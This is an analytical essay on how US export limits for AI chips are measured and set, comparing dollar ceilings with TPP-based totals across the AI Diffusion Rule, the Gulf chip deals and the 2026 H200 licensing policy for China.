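Suppose an exporter earns $10 billion from foreign chip sales in each of two successive years. In the first year it sells only Nvidia's H100, and in the second it sells only the GB300, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $28,000 in 2024. Its *Methodology* gives a range of $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300, and this example uses $43,000. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists the GB300's performance as 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations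 per second, which is multiplied by 4 bits to give a TPP of 60,000.

| | Year 1: H100 | Year 2: GB300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Price per chip | $28,000 | $43,000 |
| Chips exported | 357,000 | 233,000 |
| TPP per chip | 15,800 | 60,000 |
| Total TPP exported | 5.7 billion | 14.0 billion |

In the second year, the exporter ships a third fewer chips but about 2.5 times as much computing power (2.2 to 2.8 times across Epoch AI's range of GB300 prices). Exports would have appeared unchanged under a $10 billion ceiling on sales value and would have appeared to fall under a ceiling on the number of chips.

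Real exporters sell a mixture of old and new chips, so the change from year to year is usually smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 23% more TPP in 2024 than in 2023, and 91% more in 2025 than in 2024. Since 2023, TPP per dollar has trended upward by about 49% a year after inflation. At that rate, a government would have to cut its dollar ceiling by a third every year to keep exports of computing power steady. Carter's yearly adjustment for inflation would instead raise the ceiling.

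A fixed schedule of cuts would not work well either, because the gains come in bursts when a new generation of chips arrives. If exporters had sold the average mix of chips up to the limit, a ceiling that fell by a third each year would have cut exported computing power by 17% in 2024 and then let it grow by 28% in 2025.

A dollar ceiling would also favour the strongest chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell to China under American rules. In early 2025, H20s cost three times as much per unit of TPP as H100s, so the same amount of computing power would have used up three times as much of the allowance if sold as H20s. Buyers competing for a share of a dollar ceiling would have had good reason to ask for stronger chips.

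How much more a dollar buys depends on the physical measure, though. IFP warns that TPP can mislead across generations because it fully counts Blackwell chips' fast 4-bit arithmetic, which older chips lack and which developers had hardly begun to use for training as of December 2025. At 8 bits, Blackwell's B300 delivers about 1.4 times as much speed per dollar as the older H200. IFP finds the two chips about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for running models. The choice of measure also affects estimates of growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

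Physical units therefore have errors of their own, and a government would have to choose which unit to use. But a given chip's TPP does not change with its price, so an exporter cannot ship more of those chips under the ceiling by cutting the price.

### Changing prices and exports without a sale

Rental prices can change quickly, so the same amount of money can soon buy a different amount of computing. Renting an H100 cost $2.69 an hour in early August 2026 and $3.28 a month later because companies that could not get enough newer chips turned to older ones, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. A $100 million ceiling on rentals would have allowed 37 million hours at the first price and 30 million at the second. The H200's rental price had risen by 160% since January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA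 Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. At that price, the same money rents less than 40% as much time as it did in January.

A dollar ceiling would therefore allow fewer chips to be exported during a shortage and more during a glut. The stricter limit during a shortage might suit a government that wanted to keep scarce chips at home. But a rival could build up capacity most cheaply during a glut, when the ceiling would do the least to stop it.

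Hardware prices reflect both scarcity and real improvement, and a dollar total does not separate the two. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of Nvidia's newest chips, Vera Rubin, will cost large cloud companies about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Memory accounts for about $2 million of the new price, partly because the rack has more of it and partly because memory prices are soaring everywhere.

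Some exports involve no sale. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and have mostly used them in their own data centres, though Google has recently begun selling some to customers. If Google installs its chips in a data centre it owns abroad, someone has to put a value on them. Epoch AI values such chips at what the company pays its manufacturing partners, which leaves out the large profit margin that Nvidia's customers pay. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e provides almost six times as much TPP per dollar as the H100 and 2.5 times as much as the GB300. If a ceiling used the same method, Google could install 2.5 times as much computing power abroad as a competitor that bought GB300s with an equal allowance.

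Officials could instead estimate a market price, but even a widely traded product may not have a single market price. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A cloud company valuing the computing time its foreign subsidiary uses would presumably choose the lower figure.

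Model weights that anyone can download are free, so they would never count towards a dollar ceiling, however capable the model. Aircraft given away as aid pose a similar problem, but SIPRI's solution is hard to apply to model weights. SIPRI can count donated aircraft and compare each one with a similar aircraft of known cost, but nobody can count downloaded copies of a model, and there is no agreed scale of AI capability.

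The cost of providing the same API service is falling. Nvidia says that a Vera Rubin rack produces tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, at about a tenth of the cost of a GB200 rack (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). If a developer passed the whole saving on to its customers, $1 billion of API sales would deliver about ten times as much output from the same model. Prices could fall by less if developers kept part of the saving as profit, though more efficient models would push them down further. A dollar ceiling covering both rentals and API access could therefore become looser for API access and stricter for rentals in the same year.

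### The case for money

The best argument for using sales value is that companies and customs offices already record it. Perlo Freeman points out that most industries have exceptionally good trade statistics because customs officers record legal shipments in both the exporting and importing countries. Arms are an exception because no set of customs codes identifies them. Military aircraft, for example, fall into the same broad categories as civilian ones. Part of SIPRI's difficulty with prices is therefore specific to weapons.

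Customs data on AI hardware are good enough for some purposes, but the categories can be too wide for setting a ceiling. Epoch AI used the data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The Federal Reserve (2026) also tracks AI-related imports month by month. But a study reported in Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion* classed 23% of all American imports in 2025 as AI-related, and nearly half of that trade was in goods such as electrical equipment, networking parts and cooling systems. A ceiling based on such a category would limit those goods as well as chips.

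Company accounts are more precise. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter, and it came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip types, then divides each share by an estimated price to work out how many chips Nvidia sold. Up to October 2025, this method gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave 4 million. For Blackwell it gives 2.54 million, about 15% below Huang's 3 million. Even with an error of that size, the method would reveal a company that reported only half its sales, but the error is almost twice the 8% cut that Carter tried to make in arms sales.

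Sales value also has the advantage that auditors check company revenue every year, while no comparable profession checks totals of TPP. However, GAO's auditors found the errors in the arms ceiling only after officials had set it.

Sales value also includes services. SIPRI's index leaves out the $2 billion of support in the Lakota deal, and a ceiling in TPP would leave out software, maintenance and the engineers who help a foreign customer train a model. The omission would be small for Nvidia, whose software and cloud services brought in about $2 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $100 billion for AI computing as a whole. But a ceiling in TPP could miss most of the business of a company that mainly sold expertise.

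The argument for measuring exports in dollars therefore holds for services, which a government could place under a separate dollar limit. It would also hold if the aim were financial, such as keeping chip companies from depending too heavily on one foreign market. It is much weaker for chips, because an invoice that lists the price normally also lists the model and quantity, which officials can use to calculate the TPP. They could still use revenue to check the reported TPP. If an exporter reported $10 billion from GB300 sales but only 5.7 billion TPP, it would have either charged more than twice the usual price or left out more than half of its chips.

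## Computing-power allocations by country: the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS set limits, measured in TPP, on how much AI computing power most countries could import under American export law. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how well its limits would have worked, but the text shows how officials decided what would count, for whom and when.

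The rule sorted the world into three groups. Buyers in 18 friendly destinations could import chips almost freely. BIS would normally refuse licences for Macau and for arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. The remaining countries, more than 100, formed a middle group with limits on quantity. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that this group put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen. The middle group also included Poland and the Baltic states, which are NATO members.

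### A total for each country

Each middle-group country had a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The rule, archived online in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), directed BIS to approve most applications until the licences it had issued for a country reached that total, and then to refuse the rest. A country could double its total by giving the US government certain assurances, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie.

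Dividing the total by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 (H100) ≈ 49,900 chips

790,000,000 ÷ 60,000 (GB300) ≈ 13,200 chips

The GB300 figure uses IFP's listed specification. CSIS reaches almost the same number from another firm's data, and gives about 22,000 for the B200, which is faster than the H100 but slower than the GB300. News reports usually described the limit as 50,000 chips, the figure for the H100, but buyers were already moving to newer chips. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

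The permitted TPP stays the same as the number of chips falls, so it is misleading for CSIS to treat the falling number as a sign that the limit would become more restrictive. The permitted TPP would also have become cheaper to buy. At the prices in the earlier comparison of chip generations, 49,900 H100s cost about $1.4 billion and 13,200 GB300s about $570 million.

Newer chips might have given a country more capacity for running models within the same allocation. Epoch AI's index of inference performance rates one GB300 at eight times an H200, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A country could have filled its allocation with 49,900 H200s, which count the same as H100s, or with 13,200 GB300s, which together have about twice the capacity of the H200s on this index. The advantage could be smaller in practice, since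 the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated throughput in a test with the model Kimi K3.

The total was cumulative, so a country could have bought the full amount at any time from 2025 through 2027. A country that used it up in the spring of 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 to buy more, unless BIS raised the figure. BIS officials said in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a three-year plan would make the policy predictable for industry. They gave no figures for later years because security needs and the AI industry were changing too quickly.

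The rule described the total as an "installed base", but BIS would have counted licences. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, which helped countries that had bought early. Weaker chips such as the H20 did not count either, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), so a country at its limit could have kept buying them.

Carter's officials had the same problem when they counted arms agreements that buyers later cancelled. BIS reduced the problem by requiring a purchase order with each application and generally licensing no more than the order specified. This also made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's total before it had a customer. BIS did not divide the total among sellers in advance, so it would have served them in the order they applied.

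### The annual exception for small orders

The licence exception for small orders, unlike the country total, had an annual limit. Each recipient was allowed 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s or 450 GB300s) each calendar year. Chips exported under the exception did not count towards the country's total, according to CSIS.

Several sellers might supply the same buyer without knowing about one another, so BIS made the buyer track its own total. Before a shipment, the buyer had to certify that it had not reached its limit for the year, and the seller then sent the certificate to BIS. The buyer also had to tell BIS when it reached the limit. For larger orders, of about 200 H100s, the seller had to notify BIS before shipping. A company and all its subsidiaries shared one allowance, so it could not get more by setting up another subsidiary.

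But with no limit on the number of buyers, thirty unrelated companies in one country could together have imported 51,000 H100s in a single year, more than the country's three-year total. Smugglers could have done the same by setting up companies that appeared unrelated.

### Limits on individual companies

BIS also planned to approve certain data-centre companies in advance. Their chips would not count towards any country's total, and they would not need a licence for each shipment. Approved companies would have their own limits, which are the closest any American rule has come to a ceiling for each exporter.

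A company with its headquarters in the United States or a friendly destination could apply for "universal" approval, which covered data centres in every country outside the embargoed group. It could then buy as many chips as it liked, but the rule limited where it could put them. The base for the calculation was the combined TPP of all the advanced AI chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. For an American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s, the limits would have been:

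| Location of the chips | Largest share | H100s' worth of TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| All middle-group countries together | 25% | 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | 7% | 70,000 |

Companies from friendly countries such as France or Japan faced the 25% and 7% limits but not the 50% one. To use its whole 25%, a company would have needed data centres in at least four middle-group countries.

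These caps are ratios, so the amount of computing power they allow grows with the company. If the company in the table had already reached 7% in Malaysia, it could have added 7 chips there for every 93 of the same type that it added elsewhere. Closing an old data centre in Texas would have raised each foreign country's share, even if the company exported nothing.

The limits were generous for the largest companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. With a world total of 15 million H100-equivalents, that is an average of 2.1 million each. A company of that size could have put about 150,000 in Malaysia, three times Malaysia's own total, and five such companies could have put 750,000 there. The country total therefore limited only how much computing power could go to owners that BIS had not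 approved, and a country could contain far more than its total.

Smaller companies could have placed fewer chips in each middle-group country. A cloud company that owned 50,000 H100s could have placed only 3,500 of them in any one of these countries, too few for a large data centre.

CSIS cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that the United States already had over 50% of AI data-centre capacity, and more than 75% together with friendly countries. The average company would therefore have met the wider limits without changing its plans. Oracle was an exception because it planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to take it over the 7% limit unless it expanded quickly in friendly countries.

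Companies from middle-group countries could apply for "national" approval, which covered one country at a time. BIS gave them an allowance in TPP that rose each quarter until 2027. The table shows four of the steps:

| Period | TPP allowed per company in each country | In H100s | In GB300s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 10,600 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 26,400 |
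| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 | 71,200 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 84,400 |

These figures limited the stock a company held, not its imports in a quarter, so it could replace chips that broke or that it sold. By 2027, one approved company could have held more than six times the total for all the unapproved buyers in its country. A company approved in three countries would have had three such allowances.

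This gave foreign operators a strong reason to seek approval. In return, BIS required approved companies to meet strict security standards and stop depending on Chinese suppliers of advanced chips and networking equipment. For national approval, the company's government also had to reach an arrangement with the United States where appropriate. CSIS expected the process to be slow because four federal departments would review each application.

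BIS would have checked the limits mainly against the companies' own figures. Each approved company had to report its chips at every facility on 1 February and 1 August, including those it had lost, resold or moved. The 50% limit applied on those dates, so an American company could apparently have exceeded it in between. A company with universal approval also had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre. If a company broke the conditions, BIS could withdraw its approval. The company would then have needed a licence for further shipments, but the chips already installed would have stayed in place.

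The company limits still did not set a ceiling for each exporter. They applied to the owner of the chips, so Nvidia could have sold any amount abroad as long as each buyer stayed within its own limits. A model developer that rented its computing power would have owned few or no chips that counted toward the limits. The rule also let approved companies offer API access to foreign customers and rent out chips for running models.

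### A fixed total in a growing market

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The world's stock has grown at nearly the same pace. At a steady 2.6 times a year, a country's 49,900 H100s would have made up a rapidly falling share of it:

| January | World stock in H100-equivalents | One country's total as a share |
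| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 5.8 million | 0.9% |
| 2026 | 15 million | 0.3% |
| 2027 | 39 million | 0.1% |
| 2028 | 101 million | 0.05% |

The 2026 stock is an estimate by Epoch AI, and the other rows are calculated by applying the growth rate to it. The projection for 2028 is in line with the forecast in Satariano, Mozur and colleagues' *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the number of AI chips will grow tenfold between August 2026 and the end of 2028.

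The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. That is 14 times what a middle-group country could have imported in three years under the rule.

The allowance for approved foreign operators would have kept up with the world stock for longer. It was set to rise 2.7 times between the last quarter of 2025 and the last quarter of 2026, about as fast as the world stock, but by only 19% in 2027. The percentage limits on American companies needed no schedule, because a company whose stock of chips grew 2.6 times could place 2.6 times as many abroad.

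Whether a shrinking share is a fault depends on the purpose of the limit. According to CSIS, the aim was to keep middle-group countries at least a generation behind the most advanced models, which the rule defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A fixed total keeps a country's share small, but it doesn't necessarily prevent the country from training such a model. At their peak 8-bit speed, 49,900 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. At a fifth of that speed, which is more realistic for training, they would need about two months.

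CSIS thought these countries would probably lack the capacity for such a training run. That is likely if dozens of companies and universities split the chips. It is less likely if a government buys the whole allocation for one data centre, and CSIS itself expected governments to take control of who got the chips.

### The government's reasons and the objections

BIS gave its reasons in the rule's preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces. Officials feared that advanced models would help hostile states or groups with military planning, mass surveillance, cyberattacks, and chemical or biological weapons. They also expected large economic and social benefits if trustworthy companies ran the models under secure conditions. These concerns and expected benefits explain why approved companies received much larger allocations than unapproved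 ones.

The country totals were also meant to limit chip smuggling. CSIS reads them as an admission that American officials could not track every chip through every distributor. With fewer spare chips in countries such as Malaysia, fewer could be smuggled to China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the totals were also meant to give Washington leverage in deals with other governments, since a country that wanted its total doubled would have had to offer something in return.

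Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company called the rule essential to competing with China and stopping smuggling, and asked the Trump administration to strengthen it.

Most chip and cloud companies that commented publicly on the rule opposed it. Before the rule was published, Oracle complained in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that volume limits would shrink the market for American suppliers and push other countries towards Chinese technology. Nvidia and AMD made the same argument about China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule signalled to 120 nations that they could not count on the United States for AI.

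The argument about Chinese competition was weak in the short run. SemiAnalysis expected China to produce 1.8 million of Huawei's AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million chips, most of them much faster, in the United States alone. China needed its chips at home and had few to export. The argument is harder to dismiss over a longer period. CSIS thought that middle-group countries might jointly build a modest chip industry, or rely on China's open-weight models, which need no US licence.

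Partner governments objected to their rank as much as to the quantities they were allotted. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the friendly list, although all 27 belong to a single market. A spokesman for the European Commission said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS could have avoided some of this resentment by setting limits for companies alone, but then it would have had less to offer governments in exchange for assurances.

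### Non-enforcement and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule in a BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, and it promised a replacement. CSIS had predicted that Trump would probably keep the rule and expand it.

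A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the country totals and company limits stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, although many news reports said that the government had rescinded the rule. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, which had audited Carter's arms ceiling, to examine the press release under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can then overturn them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet final, but that the instruction not to enforce the regulation was itself a rule under the act, and BIS had not submitted it to Congress.

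The delay also confused exporters, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten older controls that the government still wanted to keep. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that a licence requirement from 2023 still covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026 as part of a new rule on rented computing power. It released the new rule on 16 November, to take effect on publication on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The new rule abolished the country groups and the programme for approving data-centre companies, as the law firm Katten notes in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). As with Carter's arms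 ceiling, the repeal needed no vote in Congress.

### The Gulf deals and the 2026 draft

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. In May 2025, the month the administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies with data centres there.

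Unlike the country totals, this was an annual figure, and it counted chips instead of TPP. Half a million H100s would come to 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the Diffusion Rule's three-year total, and half a million GB300s to 30 billion, or 38 times that total. The TPP would keep growing as Nvidia improved its chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports Epoch AI's calculation that each chip in Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, has about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity for running AI agents.

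Comparing the deal with country totals exaggerates the policy change, because most of the chips were for American companies, and the Diffusion Rule would not have counted those chips if BIS had approved the companies. G42's share of a hundred thousand GB300s a year is a fairer comparison. It amounts to 6 billion TPP a year, more than an approved foreign operator could have held in one country in 2027, after three years of growth in the limit.

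The government licensed much less than this at first. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, to G42, and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Each authorisation covered 2.1 billion TPP. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved company 1.6 billion at that date and 2.7 billion by the following spring. G42 could have received about as many chips under the old rule a few months later, if BIS had approved it.

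The reported figure of 500,000 chips came from a preliminary understanding between governments, and 35,000 was the most that sellers were allowed to ship. Neither figure measures how many chips reached the Gulf.

The licences reportedly came with a price. For every dollar spent on AI infrastructure at home, the buyer's country had to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have extended this approach to other countries. It had three levels:

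| Size of the order | What the draft required |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | A faster, simpler review |
| Medium-sized clusters | Permission to apply, disclosure of the buyer's business, and inspections by American officials |
| 200,000 GB300s or more for one organisation in one country | Talks between governments, security assurances, and investment in American AI infrastructure |

All of these were thresholds. An order of 1,000 GB300s comes to 60 million TPP, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule let a buyer import in a year without a licence. The largest category began at 12 billion TPP, 15 times a country's total under that rule, and had no upper limit, so a buyer could have kept ordering as long as it could pay and its government would negotiate.

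The investment condition would have worked somewhat like the 50% limit on American companies, since growth abroad would have required growth in the United States. But the condition was set in dollars, so a foreign government could have met it by paying for land, buildings and power lines in the United States while spending its money at home on chips. Tom's Hardware calculates that a one-for-one condition would also have roughly doubled the price of a large cluster for foreign buyers.

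On 26 February 2026 the department sent the draft to the White House office that reviews regulations, and it withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the draft had never got beyond an early stage.

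## A cap set as a share of domestic sales: Nvidia H200 chips for China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Until then BIS had normally refused licences for chips of this class. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced the refusals with case-by-case review, subject to conditions that include the cap of 50% of American shipments.

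BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's country totals, but it has issued licences for the H200, and a congressional committee has published records of those licences.

### What an exporter has to show

The new policy covers chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 is well below both thresholds, and AMD's competing MI325X is just below them. Only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau qualify. BIS still normally refuses licences to ship the chips from a third country, or to a Chinese company's data centre outside China.

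The rule's preamble describes the 50% limit as a limit on "shipments", but the binding text counts TPP. For a single chip model, the two measures give the same result because every H200 has the same TPP. They could differ if an exporter applied for several chip models at once, since the wording does not clearly rule out adding their TPP together. Nvidia could then use its large American sales of the older H100 to justify exporting more H200s.

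Sales in the United States count from the chip's launch to the date of the licence application, so the cap is a running total with no yearly limit. Only chips for use inside the United States count, so sales to an American company's data centre in Brazil would not raise the cap. The limit, read literally, covers every company's exports of the chip to China, but a distributor applying for a licence would know only its own exports.

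The exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order for advanced chips, and will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. It must describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and guard the hardware, and must list any remote users from China and seven other countries.

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. It can test a sample of its own choosing instead of every chip.

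Testing in the United States also made it possible to tax the sales. The day after BIS released the rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The H200 is made abroad and the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips must enter the country and incur the duty before going to China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that this route may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports. IAPS estimated that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies sales of 900,000 chips at $30,000 each.

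### How many chips half of American sales would be

Nvidia gives BIS its American sales figures but does not publish them, so outsiders have to estimate the cap. CNAS judged that 2 million of the 4.3 million Hopper chips in Epoch AI's estimate were H200s, and assumed that 85% of those went to American customers:

2,000,000 × 85% × 50% = 850,000 H200s

AMD had sold enough MI325Xs to equal another 97,000 H200s. Adding them gives the figure of almost 900,000 that most later commentary has used:

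(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 85% × 50% ≈ 890,000 H200-equivalents

CNAS counted only these two chips because only they met both the BIS conditions and the technical criteria for the tariff, and it assumed that the government would license only chips on which it could collect the tariff. CNAS estimated that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS licensed every chip below its thresholds. By the same arithmetic, H100s would account for about 980,000 of the increase, and AMD's other chips for most of the rest.

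The 85% is the least certain number in the calculation. CNAS derived it from a survey of where the world's AI supercomputers were in early 2025, rather than from H200 sales. Epoch AI's later estimate of where AI computing power ended up implies an American share of about 80% outside China, which would lower the H200 cap slightly, to 800,000.

The cap is high by any of these estimates. The 850,000 H200s come to about 13.4 billion TPP, 17 times a middle-group country's total under the Diffusion Rule. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026. That number is the average of two forecasts, one more than twice the other, but even the higher one is below the cap.

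### Why a share of past sales differs from a yearly amount

American buyers had largely moved on to newer chips by the time BIS issued the rule, so most of the allowance was available on the first day and would grow little after that. In the example below, American customers have already bought 1.7 million units of a chip and buy fewer each year. The table compares the additional exports that a 50% ratio would permit with those permitted under a yearly ceiling of 300,000.

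| | American purchases | New exports under the ratio | New exports under the yearly ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 200,000 | 950,000 | 300,000 |
| Year 2 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 300,000 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Total | 250,000 | 975,000 | 900,000 |

The three-year totals are similar, but under the ratio nearly all the chips could arrive in the first year, when they are most useful. In the fourth year, the yearly ceiling would allow another 300,000 chips, while the ratio would allow none. If the exporter sold nothing in the first year, it would lose that year's allowance of 300,000 chips under a yearly ceiling that did not carry over, but it would lose nothing under the ratio.

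IAPS and CNAS disagree about how close the H200 is to the last row. IAPS expected the cap to grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, which would require American customers to keep buying 300,000 a quarter. It based this on Nvidia's production in 2024, when Hopper chips were still the company's main product. CNAS expected little growth because Epoch AI's data showed that Hopper sales had peaked around the end of 2024 and then dropped sharply. The CNAS view is more likely because it uses more recent data.

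A ratio also delays exports of new chips. A chip that has just gone on sale has almost no allowance, and China can receive large numbers only after American customers have received twice as many. Tom's Hardware noted that a chip Nvidia designed only for China would have no American sales and so no allowance.

But each chip model has its own cap, and the rule does not limit their total. If BIS raised its performance thresholds to admit Blackwell chips, they would immediately get a separate allowance. If 85% of the 2.54 million Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's estimate went to American customers, the allowance would be half of that, or 1.1 million chips. Even if all were the slower B200s, they would have nearly three times the TPP of the whole H200 allowance. IAPS noted in January that no law prevented BIS from making this change.

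As long as BIS doesn't change the thresholds, the American lead should grow. CNAS calculated that American computing power had historically tripled each year, while the exports allowed to China would stay roughly fixed. It thought this would reduce but not eliminate the harm from H200 sales.

### Reasons, objections and what BIS could check

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, argued that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to the rule, the conditions should also keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months, arguing that shutting American chipmakers out of China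 would help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express (2026).

CNAS replied that Chinese AI companies say the shortage of advanced chips is their main obstacle, so the exports would erode American developers' advantage. It also considered the 50% limit a statement of policy that the administration could change or exceed at any time. The rule's text supports this reading, because an application without the required certifications faces only a presumption of denial, which officials can override. BIS also issued the rule without asking for public comment and can amend it the same way.

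The certifications about supply look hard to make honestly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the H200, uses the same process and packaging lines for the better Blackwell chips. Its chief executive had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, the largest maker of the memory that AI chips need, had sold its whole output for 2026. CNAS could not see how an exporter could credibly show that selling chips to China would not reduce the supply for American customers.

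IAPS doubted that BIS could catch a false certification. An American customer whose order arrived late might complain, but would have to connect the delay to a Chinese sale, and the factories have no reason to tell BIS how they allocate capacity. Under the rule, BIS will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Tom's Hardware reported that BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, which left it less able to do these checks.

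The promises about what happens inside China are weaker still. CNAS thought it unrealistic to expect companies such as Alibaba to screen out military users, because Chinese law requires them to assist the armed forces. IAPS added that threatening to stop future sales would not deter a buyer that had already received hundreds of thousands of chips. BIS could reduce this problem by licensing small batches and basing each decision on the buyer's conduct so far.

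Chinese buyers also had a chance to comment on the conditions. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a congressional committee on 2 December 2026 that the Commerce Department had shared its draft conditions with Nvidia early in the year. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed their position to officials, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the edits. The department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants and that the result protected national security.

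These objections apply less to the ratio than to the other conditions. Nvidia's accounts show how many H200s it has sold and to whom, the laboratory confirms what each shipment contains, and an auditor could compare the two totals. If BIS wants to enforce the rule, it can enforce the ratio more easily than any other part.

### Licences for 880,000 chips

Export licences in the United States are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the applications for China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). From December 2025 to May 2026 companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them.

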